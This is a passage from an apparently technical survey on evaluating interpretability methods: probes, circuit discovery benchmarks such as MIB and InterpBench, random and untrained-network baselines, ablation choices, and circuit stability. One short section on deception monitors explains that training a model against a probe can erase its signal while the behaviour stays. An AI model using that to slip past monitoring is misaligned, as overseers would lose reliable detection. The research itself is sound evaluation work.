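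*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in models that write code. It used an existing classification of variables by their role in a program, such as a "stepper", which runs through a predictable series of values, or a "most-wanted holder", which keeps the best value so far. Across five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, probes for 11 such roles had AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.913. Giving the variables neutral names lowered the scores by less than 2 points, so the probes' performance did not depend mostly on the names.

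The researchers intervened only on the three Gemma models, mostly using SAE features associated with the roles. They removed a feature while the model wrote a program, then checked whether the role had disappeared and whether the program still passed its tests.

| Model | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and program passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 (45%) | 2 of 91 (2%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 (66%) | 4 of 109 (4%) |
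| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 (70%) | 15 of 187 (8%) |

Removing the features mostly damages the program, as the second column shows. The test needs its fifth step because the first column alone would look like strong evidence that the features control the roles. Rates of successful changes were 1.3 to 3.7 points higher than with random directions, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero in all three models.

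This provides little evidence about the probes' own directions. Vasson and colleagues compared those directions with SAE features only under a rule that limited damage to correctness, and the rule selected no intervention in 10 of 11 combinations of model and role. In the remaining combination, the chosen direction succeeded on one task in five, the same as a random direction.

### When decodability is enough

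A monitor that only flags something does not need a causal direction. AxBench's probes would be poor at making Gemma-2 talk about a concept, but this does not matter to someone who only wants to detect it. A monitor mainly needs to stay accurate on new kinds of input and produce few false alarms.

A high AUROC does not show that a probe will be accurate at a fixed threshold. The probes for variable roles gave a program a higher score than an edited version without the role in 81 to 88% of pairs, but at thresholds the researchers had chosen in advance, they still reported the role in 68 to 71% of the edited programs. False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when the event is rare. If 1% of outputs are deceptive, and a monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, only about 8% of its alarms will be correct.

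Causal evidence matters again if developers train a model to avoid triggering the monitor, because if the probe reads something the model does not use, training can remove that signal without changing the behaviour. A probe that reads a property correlated with its target is also likely to fail when the correlation breaks, so a monitor's test set should include cases where only one of the two is present.

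MIB is little help in choosing a probe for either purpose. Its causal variable track scores featurizers, not ordinary probes. A researcher could submit a probe's direction as a single-feature featurizer, but the score would leave out the probe's accuracy, its selectivity on random labels and any damage to other abilities. The track also needs a causal model of the task. Such a model is easy to write for addition, but researchers have not agreed on what a swap should do for truthfulness or deception, which many probes are meant to detect.

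## Checking the score against known circuits and chance

Nobody knows the true circuit behind any behaviour of an ordinary language model, so researchers can't compare a circuit that has a good CMD with the true one. They can instead test their methods on networks they built around a known circuit, work out what score chance alone would give, and change the intervention to see whether the circuit still scores well.

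### Networks with a built-in circuit

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program computes, at every position in a text, the share of tokens so far that are "x". *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-layer network for this task. An MLP block in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. Those two components are the circuit, so a good discovery method should return both and nothing else.

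Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. Most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, and their features don't share directions, whereas researchers believe features in language models do. A method could do well on compiled networks by exploiting the zeros.

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that combine a known circuit with more realistic weights. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained them by turning the swap test for causal variables into a training objective:

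1. Pick a component of the compiled circuit and the matching component of the new network.
2. In both, replace that component's activation with its value on another input.
3. Adjust the new network's weights to make the two outputs agree.

This procedure, interchange intervention training, never swaps the components outside the circuit, so they can learn to perform part of the computation. A network could then pass every swap test and still depend on components that are supposed to be irrelevant. Gupta and colleagues' stricter version also swaps the outside components and penalises the network if its output changes. They trained their 16 main models until, on the validation data, every swap inside the circuit had the predicted effect and every swap outside it had none.

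### Precision, recall and AUROC

With a known circuit, researchers can count correct edges directly. Precision is the share of the edges selected by a method that belong to the circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit's edges that the method selected. Suppose a network has eight edges, three of them in the circuit, and the method ranks those three first, third and sixth.

| Edges kept | Circuit edges among them | Precision | Recall | Share of the other edges kept |
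|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

AUROC doesn't require choosing a size. It is the area under the curve of recall against the last column, and it equals the probability that a random circuit edge ranks above a random edge outside the circuit. The circuit edge ranks higher in 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 of the 3 × 5 = 15 such pairs here, so AUROC is 0.73. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.5.

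AUROC can be high even when a method fails to pick out the circuit, if the circuit is a tiny part of the network. Suppose 10 of 1,000 edges form the circuit, and a method ranks 50 wrong edges above all ten. Each circuit edge still ranks above 940 of the 990 other edges, so AUROC is about 0.95, but a researcher who keeps the top ten edges gets none of the circuit. Precision at the circuit's true size is therefore a useful second measure.

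### How MIB's methods do on a known circuit

Mueller and colleagues followed InterpBench and trained a model with a built-in IOI circuit. The table lists each method's AUROC on that model next to its CMD for IOI in GPT-2 Small, where the true circuit is unknown.

| Method | AUROC, built-in circuit (1 is best) | CMD, GPT-2 Small (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
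| EAP with optimal ablations | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| IFR | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| NAP with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| NAP | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The random ranking scored 0.44 rather than the 0.5 expected by chance, which illustrates the noise in the score. If a circuit has 10 of 1,000 edges, a single random ranking typically scores about 0.09 above or below 0.5. Gaps of a few hundredths between methods, such as 0.71 versus 0.74, therefore mean little.

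Exact patching has an AUROC of 0.28, so reversing its ranking would give 0.72. Mueller and colleagues give two possible explanations for its poor results, a small sample and the assumption that edges are independent. The second is more likely here, because noise from a small sample would pull AUROC towards 0.5, not below it.

Across the ten methods, excluding the random scores, the rank correlation between the two columns is about zero, and it is still only about 0.35 without exact patching. IFR finds the built-in circuit as well as EAP-IG-inputs does but has a far worse CMD. Mean ablation slightly improves EAP's AUROC but makes its CMD about ten times as bad. So, at least for IOI, a good score on one test does not reliably indicate a good score on the other.

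Results from one model are also weak evidence for ranking methods. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 models and found that ACDC clearly beat a mask-learning method that selects whole components (*p* ≈ 0.0004). EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) was competitive with ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* also reports a gap between EAP-IG and EAP on ten InterpBench tasks. Circuits from EAP-IG gave the full model's answer at least 99.7% of the time on every task, but circuits from EAP did so only 26% of the time on one task and 59% on another. In MIB's single model, however, EAP scores slightly higher than EAP-IG-inputs.

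### Why success may not carry over

The strict training used in InterpBench removes much of what makes real circuits hard to find. It penalises any component outside the circuit that affects the output, so the trained models have neither the backup components nor the many weak contributors found in GPT-2 Small. This gives the models the clean division between the circuit and the rest of the network that discovery methods assume.

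The built-in circuits are also tiny. In the 84 models that Khan and colleagues worked with, circuits averaged 1.94 components and never had more than ten. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit has 26 heads, while InterpBench's version of IOI has only a few steps, each taking up an entire layer of a six-layer network. Because each model does a single task, it has too few features to need overlapping directions.

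Gupta and colleagues have some evidence that their networks are realistic. For 11 tasks, they removed the components that ACDC had rejected and compared the resulting accuracy in the compiled network, their own network, and one trained in the ordinary way. Their networks tracked the ordinary ones more closely than the compiled ones did. But the ordinary networks were trained on the same small algorithmic tasks, so the comparison provides little evidence about language models with billions of parameters.

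Even when the correct circuit is known, its edges can be listed in more than one way. InterpBench specifies which components matter and keeps those components whole when it runs a circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* needed a list of edges instead. For one task, the listed graph translates into 30 edges, but reproducing the circuit's output took 587, because each component also sends its output to places that the graph leaves out. Precision and AUROC both depend on which of the two lists is treated as correct.

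Known circuits can be used to test explanations of what components do, as well as claims about where they are. Khan and colleagues gave language model agents a circuit and asked them to work out by experiment what each component does. The agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the correct role label from five options for 79% of components, and the agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro described the overall task correctly in 83% of cases. Khan and colleagues left out IOI because an agent might recite the published circuit instead of discovering it.

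### Random circuits of the same size

A ranking based on random scores gives the chance baseline for CPR and CMD. To judge a single circuit, a researcher needs to compare it with random circuits that have the same number of edges, scored on the same prompts with the same intervention.

Chance-level scores can be surprisingly high. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests a known circuit after replacing some of its edges with random ones, keeping its size the same. The figures are the share of test prompts on which the circuit still gives the full model's answer.

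| Circuit | Original | 5% replaced | 20% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 99% | 95% | 66% | 48% |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 Small | 99.7% | 96% | 78% | 54% |
| InterpBench task 93 | 99.9% | 86% | 46% | 11% |
| InterpBench task 111 | 97% | 95% | 92% | 90% |

On task 111, a circuit that is mostly random still agrees with the model 90% of the time, probably because the model gives the same answer to most inputs. A reported score of 92% would look impressive but would be almost no evidence that the circuit is correct. In the IOI row, by contrast, changing a fifth of the edges can be enough to turn a nearly perfect circuit into a poor one.

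A *p*-value turns the comparison into a test. Score *B* random circuits, count how many do at least as well as the circuit under test, and compute

*p* = (1 + number that do at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If 2 of 100 random circuits match the tested circuit's score, *p* is 3/101, or 0.03. Twenty random circuits are the practical minimum for getting *p* below 0.05, since the lowest possible value is then 1/21, or 0.048.

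How hard the test is depends on how the random circuits are chosen. Edges drawn at random from the whole network often don't connect, in which case the "circuit" passes nothing to the output and is easy to beat. Random paths from input to output are harder to beat, and partly randomised versions of the tested circuit, like those in the table, are harder still.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the usual criteria for a good circuit into three strict tests.

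The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. It measures the fraction of prompts on which the circuit does better and rejects equivalence if that fraction is too far from one half.

The **independence** test checks whether removing the circuit removes all information about the task. It compares the full model's score on each prompt with the score of the network without the circuit. If the two scores still vary together, some of that information lies outside the circuit.

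The **minimality** test checks whether every edge in the circuit matters. To measure the effect of removing a useless edge, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of the new edges. An edge of the original circuit fails if removing it has no more effect than removing the new edge. Because some edges will fail by chance when many are tested, the researchers divide the usual significance level by the number of edges tested to get the threshold for each one.

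They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than (predicting a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

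The IOI circuit, probably the most studied in the field, fails all three tests, partly because the tests are strict. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt therefore fails, while one that scores far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest passes. The minimality failures are harder to attribute to strictness, because for two of the circuits, Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the edges with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

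A pass on the equivalence or independence test also needs careful interpretation, because a circuit passes if the data don't reveal a problem, and a small dataset rarely reveals one. A circuit would pass much more easily on MCQA's 50 examples than on IOI's 1,000.

Shi and colleagues therefore added a more forgiving test, sufficiency, which a circuit passes if it is more faithful than a chosen share of random circuits. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, since the circuit has to beat chance to pass. They conclude that the four discovered circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

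### Untrained networks

Comparing a discovered circuit with a random one is still unfair in one respect. A discovery method searches through thousands of edges for the ones that score well, whereas the random circuit's edges are chosen without regard to score. The fair comparison is to run the same search on a network where there is nothing to find.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this comparison and takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotional content. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

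The paper collects similar results from AI. Researchers have found readable SAE features in transformers with random weights, and Sutter and colleagues aligned the IOI algorithm with random networks. Méloux and colleagues searched toy models exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks.

The proposed remedy is the *p*-value above, with untrained networks in place of random circuits. The researcher gives the same architecture new random weights, runs the whole method again, and repeats this *B* times. The paper's own experiments apply it to probes, with 100 random networks each:

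| Probe | Without the control | Against the random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer beats guessing by a wide margin | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers stand out |
| Location of places, Pythia-160M | The initial embeddings alone explain 45% of the variance | The last layers clearly stand out |

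Words like "awful" indicate sentiment, and enough of that information remains after a pass through random layers for a probe to detect it. The control therefore removes the evidence that BERT's layers computed the sentiment, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment. The Pythia experiment separates the contribution of the layers from that of the embeddings more cleanly, because it keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers. The random layers lowered the explained variance to 38%, so the trained network's advantage over them must come from its layers.

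Another control resets a single block to test whether that block matters. Shuffling the labels tests the probe's capacity to memorise, much as a control task does. A partly trained checkpoint is the most demanding control because it already has sensible embeddings and some structure.

For circuits, the argument rests on other researchers' toy models, and applying it to MIB is not straightforward. An untrained network is no more likely to predict Mary than John, so *m*(*N*) is close to *m*(∅) and the faithfulness ratio becomes unstable. A partly trained network, or one with a few blocks reset, would keep the denominator large enough to use. Scoring by KL divergence would avoid the ratio, but a circuit can easily match a network that predicts nearly the same thing for every prompt.

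*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the untrained-network test a low bar. Passing it shows that the method detects something produced by training, but two quite different circuits could both pass.

### New samples of prompts

A circuit is also an estimate from a limited set of prompts, and another set would give a somewhat different circuit. In 2025, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treated EAP-IG as a statistical estimator and found that its circuits varied even with minor experimental choices.

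*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* reports 30 runs of EAP-IG on IOI, each using 100 prompts and returning a circuit of exactly 963 edges. All 30 circuits were different. On a task that turns phrases into acronyms, where the circuit has only eight heads, 30 runs gave just four different circuits. Two circuits count as different if they disagree on a single edge, so the IOI count does not measure how much the circuits differ. On average, the IOI circuits still matched the model's answer on 98% of test prompts.

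Researchers usually measure the spread with the bootstrap, which Nikankin and colleagues used to select edges. They rerun the method on perhaps a hundred resampled sets of prompts. The edges that keep appearing are the reliable ones, and the spread of the CMD values gives an interval for the score. MIB's main tables give one value per method without an interval, so a lead of 0.01 in CMD may not hold on a new sample of prompts.

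### Changing the intervention

All these comparisons hold the intervention fixed. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed that the same circuit can get a different faithfulness score if the researcher ablates the rest of the network differently. A score therefore describes a circuit under a particular intervention, which in MIB is always counterfactual ablation.

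The problem would be minor if every circuit's score rose or fell together, since the best circuit would still score highest. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) tests whether the ranking holds by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. It measures how often misranking occurs, meaning that the circuit with higher faithfulness reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

The study covers 14 tasks. Ten come from InterpBench, and the other four are IOI, Greater-Than and acronyms in GPT-2 Small, and docstrings in a four-layer transformer. Each circuit gets two scores:

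- **Faithfulness**, on 100 validation prompts. This is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, with the sign flipped so that higher is better. Activations outside the circuit come from other prompts (resampling), from an average, or from zeros.
- **Held-out behaviour, *Q***, on 100 new prompts. This is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model, including the model's mistakes. For Greater-Than, an answer counts if the predicted year is later than the starting year. Activations outside the circuit always come from other prompts, three for each test prompt.

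The first experiment uses no discovery method. The researchers replaced some edges or heads in the published circuits with random ones, then compared the resulting circuits with one another. The table gives the share of pairs in the wrong order and, in brackets, the average loss in *Q* in percentage points.

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
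| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On Greater-Than with zero ablation, a researcher would do slightly better by tossing a coin than by picking the circuit with the higher score.

The second experiment uses circuits that discovery methods actually returned, 30 runs per method and task. These are the rates on the same four tasks:

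| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP (a learned mask) | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Changing the metric doesn't help. With resampling, the rate across all four methods is 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference. None of these metrics is CPR or CMD, though logit difference, like CPR, gives higher scores to circuits that outperform the model.

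### Is the yardstick any better?

*Q* is biased toward resampling almost by construction, because it also replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. The gap between 4.4% and 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently, but a measure that used zero ablation might well have made resampling look like the faulty method.

The rates of 13.2% to 24.4% have a different weakness. Both sides of the comparison use the same intervention, so the intervention can't explain the disagreement. That leaves the differences in metric and prompts. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

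| | Answer | Agrees with the model | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A: 0.49 / 0.51 | John | No | 0.007 |
| Circuit B: 0.99 / 0.01 | Mary | Yes | 1.39 |

*Q* favors circuit B, and the study would count higher faithfulness for A as an error. But A better describes a model that gives the two names nearly equal probability.

Many of the errors are also very small. *Q* on IOI is calculated from 300 answers, since there are 100 test prompts and three sources of activations for each. The median loss among the misranked pairs from discovery methods is 0.67 points, or two answers in 300, so another set of prompts could easily reverse the order. Under resampling, only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs involve a loss of 5 points or more, and those 36 are less than 1% of all the pairs compared. Small errors seem to explain part of EAP-IG's high error rate, since its circuits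 for IOI and Greater-Than are nearly all excellent and differ little in quality.

The evidence against zero ablation is much stronger, because some of it doesn't depend on *Q*. InterpBench task 93 has a known circuit with 111 edges. The researchers made 30 altered versions by replacing 83 of those edges at random. All 30 had higher faithfulness than the true circuit under zero ablation, but none did under resampling or mean ablation. This may be partly specific to InterpBench, whose training lets components outside the circuit add a constant to the output. Zeroing those components removes the constant. But zero ablation also ranked altered circuits above the published one in 56% of comparisons on Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small.

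The researchers attribute the misrankings to context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the whole network, and an intervention replaces many of those signals, so a circuit may score well because it is robust to the replacements. To test this, the researchers selected 100 pairs with a loss of at least 0.5 points that were misranked on both the validation and the test prompts. They then restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the intact model, at the same places for both circuits. This changed the order of 96 pairs on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

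This shows that the order can depend on a few signals from outside the circuit, but it is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original error. The search tried up to 50 random sets of signals per pair and counted the pair as repaired if any one of them worked. With 80% of the groups restored, ten tries per pair repaired 92 pairs. If the tries were independent, a 22% chance of success on each would be enough to produce that result. The researchers ran no matched control, such as restoring signals in pairs that were already in the right order and counting how many flipped to the wrong one. If those pairs flipped just as readily, the experiment would show only that close rankings are fragile. The paper acknowledges that the restored signals may also give a circuit information that it could not have computed.

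The published IOI circuit scores 99% on *Q*, the InterpBench circuits score at least 97%, and scores generally fall as random edges replace more of a circuit, so *Q* does track circuit quality to some degree. But the published docstring circuit scores only 34%, and three of the four discovery methods find circuits that score slightly higher on average. Either the published circuit is incomplete or *Q* is a poor measure for that task, and a behavioural score isn't enough to determine which.

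When two circuits are the same size, a small lead in faithfulness is a weak reason to choose one over the other. The reason is much stronger if the lead persists on new prompts under both counterfactual and mean ablation. Zero ablation is the least suitable method for choosing between circuits with similar scores, because it gives components an input they may never receive in normal use.

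## Checking whether a circuit is stable, specific and unique

A circuit can match the full model's behaviour and outperform random circuits of the same size, yet still consist mostly of components that are necessary for everything the model does. It might also combine two mechanisms that handle different prompts, or be one of many circuits that would have scored just as well. A faithfulness score can't rule out these possibilities because it measures only one circuit on one set of prompts.

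| Property | Question | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Do the same components recur across examples and rewordings? | Find a circuit for each example or wording, compare them, and run each one on the others' prompts |
| Specificity | Does removing the circuit hurt its own task more than other tasks? | Remove each task's circuit in turn and test the model on every task |
| Uniqueness | Does a different circuit score as well? | Repeat the search on new samples, or penalise overlap with circuits already found, and score the results on the same prompts |

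### One circuit for every example

Discovery methods normally average scores over all prompts before selecting a circuit, which hides any differences between prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, selected a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. Their six tasks were IOI, MCQA, both parts of ARC, two-digit addition, and Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)". Their five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B.

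In the main experiments, each prompt's circuit *C*(*i*) contains the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG or RelP scores. The task's circuit *S*(*P*) contains every component that appears in at least a share *P* of the *n* prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

Reuse@*P* = (1/*n*) Σ |*S*(*P*) ∩ *C*(*i*)| / |*C*(*i*)|

Suppose four prompts have the circuits ABCD, ABCE, ABFG and ACHI. At *P* = 50%, the task's circuit is A, B and C, which covers 3/4, 3/4, 2/4 and 2/4 of the prompt circuits, so reuse is the average, 62.5%. At *P* = 100%, only A is left, and reuse is 25%. If scores were random, almost no component would reach the top 10% on half of 1,000 prompts, so reuse at *P* = 50% would be close to zero.

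To measure specificity, Li and Subramani set a circuit's activations to zero and tested the model on 200 new prompts per task. Let Δ(*A*, *B*) be the number of percentage points of accuracy that task *A* loses when they remove task *B*'s circuit. Then

specificity gap of *A* = Δ(*A*, *A*) − average of Δ(*A*, *B*) over the other tasks *B*

If addition loses 60 points when its own circuit is removed, and an average of 58 points when one of the other five circuits is removed instead, the gap is 2 points.

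The researchers did all this twice, once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks and once with single MLP neurons, meaning the hidden units inside each block. These are the results at *P* = 50%:

| Circuits made of | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Whole components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
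| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components are stable but hardly specific. When circuits are found with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurts performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own. Circuits of neurons are specific, but few of their neurons recur from one prompt to the next. Circuits of SAE features, which Li and Subramani tested only in Gemma 2 2B, are as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more stable.

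Recurrence does not prove that a component matters. As a control, the study also removed random components of the same number and type. On Boolean expressions, removing the recurring components did little more damage than removing the random ones. Among the neuron circuits, IOI is an exception because removing its neurons did not change the model's accuracy on IOI.

### Why the component circuits overlap so much

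Part of the overlap between tasks arises because there are few MLP blocks to choose from. A prompt's circuit contains 23 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components, and only 26 of the 234 are MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks (93.5% in one and 98.5% in the other). If the circuits for two tasks each contain 22 of the 26 blocks, they must share at least 18, however different the tasks are. Each circuit would also leave only four MLP blocks for a random control of the same type.

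Removing most of a model's MLP blocks would probably ruin performance on any task, and the specificity gap can't measure differences once accuracy is as low as it can go. The neuron test removes far less. The recurring neurons cover 3.9% of a circuit that contains 10% of all neurons, and each appears in at least half of the prompt circuits, so they make up between 0.4% and 0.8% of the model's neurons. Some of the contrast between the two kinds of circuit may therefore come from the amount removed rather than from the choice of unit.

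Li and Subramani also ran a test less exposed to this problem, in which they took each pair of tasks and removed only the components in one task's circuit but not the other's. Addition passed clearly, since removing its exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, removing the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as their own, or more. A floor effect therefore doesn't fully explain the lack of specificity.

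In Llama 3.2 3B, the six EAP-IG circuits share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One of these heads gives 7.9 times as much attention to the start-of-text token as to the prompt itself. Researchers call such a head an attention sink, and it has no obvious connection with any particular task.

The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. The Jaccard index measures overlap by dividing the number of shared items by the number that appear in either set, so identical sets score 1. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Researchers who claim that two tasks share a circuit therefore need to use the same method for both, and preferably check the result with a second method.

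### Rewording the task

Recurring components are one form of stability. Another is whether a circuit still works when the prompts change, and this test doesn't require the components to match. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, began with an extreme case and ran EAP-IG on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding. In entity binding, a prompt says which object is in each of several boxes, and the model has to name the object in one of them. These are the results for circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

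| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The specialised circuits for addition and entity binding fail on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit specialised for it. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher could not tell from the mixed circuit's faithfulness alone that it combines two mechanisms.

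The same could happen within a single task if the model handles some of its prompts differently. Rai and colleagues therefore wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (two people or three), the syntax (active or passive) or the domain (names or single letters) while keeping the rule for the right answer. They found a circuit for each variant on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from the other variants of the same kind. The loss from using variant *i*'s circuit on variant *j* is

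shortfall(*i* → *j*) = *f*(*C*ⱼ on *j*) − *f*(*C*ᵢ on *j*)

Faithfulness varies somewhat with the sample of test prompts, so a small shortfall could be chance. Rai and colleagues resampled each variant's test prompts to estimate this variation, which they call a noise floor. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall exceeded the higher of the two variants' floors. The table gives the number of pairs with each outcome across GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

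| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transfer in both directions. The 86 pairs that transfer in one direction are ambiguous, because a circuit that handles three people may contain everything needed to handle two. The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms. Four of them come from IOI, the task that researchers most often discuss as if it had a single circuit.

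The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplies 101 of the pairs. The noise floor covers only the test prompts. A circuit found on another 600 prompts of the same variant might also show a shortfall, and measuring that shortfall would give a stricter floor.

Some circuits do worse on related prompts by much more than noise can explain. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item. Transfer between positions and the edge overlap between their circuits both fell steadily as the positions got further apart.

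Rai and colleagues propose clustering prompts with similar edge scores, then running an ordinary circuit discovery method on each cluster. The resulting circuits had different patterns of faithfulness, but Rai and colleagues treat the circuits as hypotheses about mechanisms, not as proof that the mechanisms differ.

### Many circuits for one computation

Circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten fillers and the same five words again, and the model should then produce the target. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They used ACDC to extract a circuit for each of three samples per condition in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

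Circuits from different bands had different edges, and the circuits for rarer words were larger. Running the circuits on one another's prompts gave no evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently, although comparing the edges by eye might suggest that it does. Edges found in only one band helped on all the bands. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also left the computation working.

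A negative result like this is informative only if the tests could have detected a real difference. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a word from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same discovery pipeline found the difference. In the copying experiment, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller differences. The test also could not detect differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

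Even repeated searches within the same band returned different edges that served the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the model has redundant routes, and that small differences between samples determine which of them a discovery method keeps. They recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This gives a more stable circuit, though it could discard a redundant route that the model uses.

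The method researchers use to run a circuit can hide these differences. Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing edge of each selected component, rather than only the chosen edges.

### Weighing the two results

The tests on reworded prompts and on word frequency suggest opposite conclusions, but they changed different things. Making a word rarer doesn't change the steps needed to copy it, whereas retrieving the eighth item instead of the first may well change the steps needed, and so may reordering the names in IOI. Franco and colleagues, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that IOI circuits for single prompts fall into families that depend on the sentence template.

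Both studies also give reasons to distrust overlap as a measure. In Rai and colleagues' experiment, the median Jaccard index for the top 5% of edges was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did. Comparing edges therefore couldn't distinguish the first two groups. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is the better test. A failed transfer doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, because the circuits may include different parts of one larger mechanism, but it does show that neither circuit fully accounts for the task.

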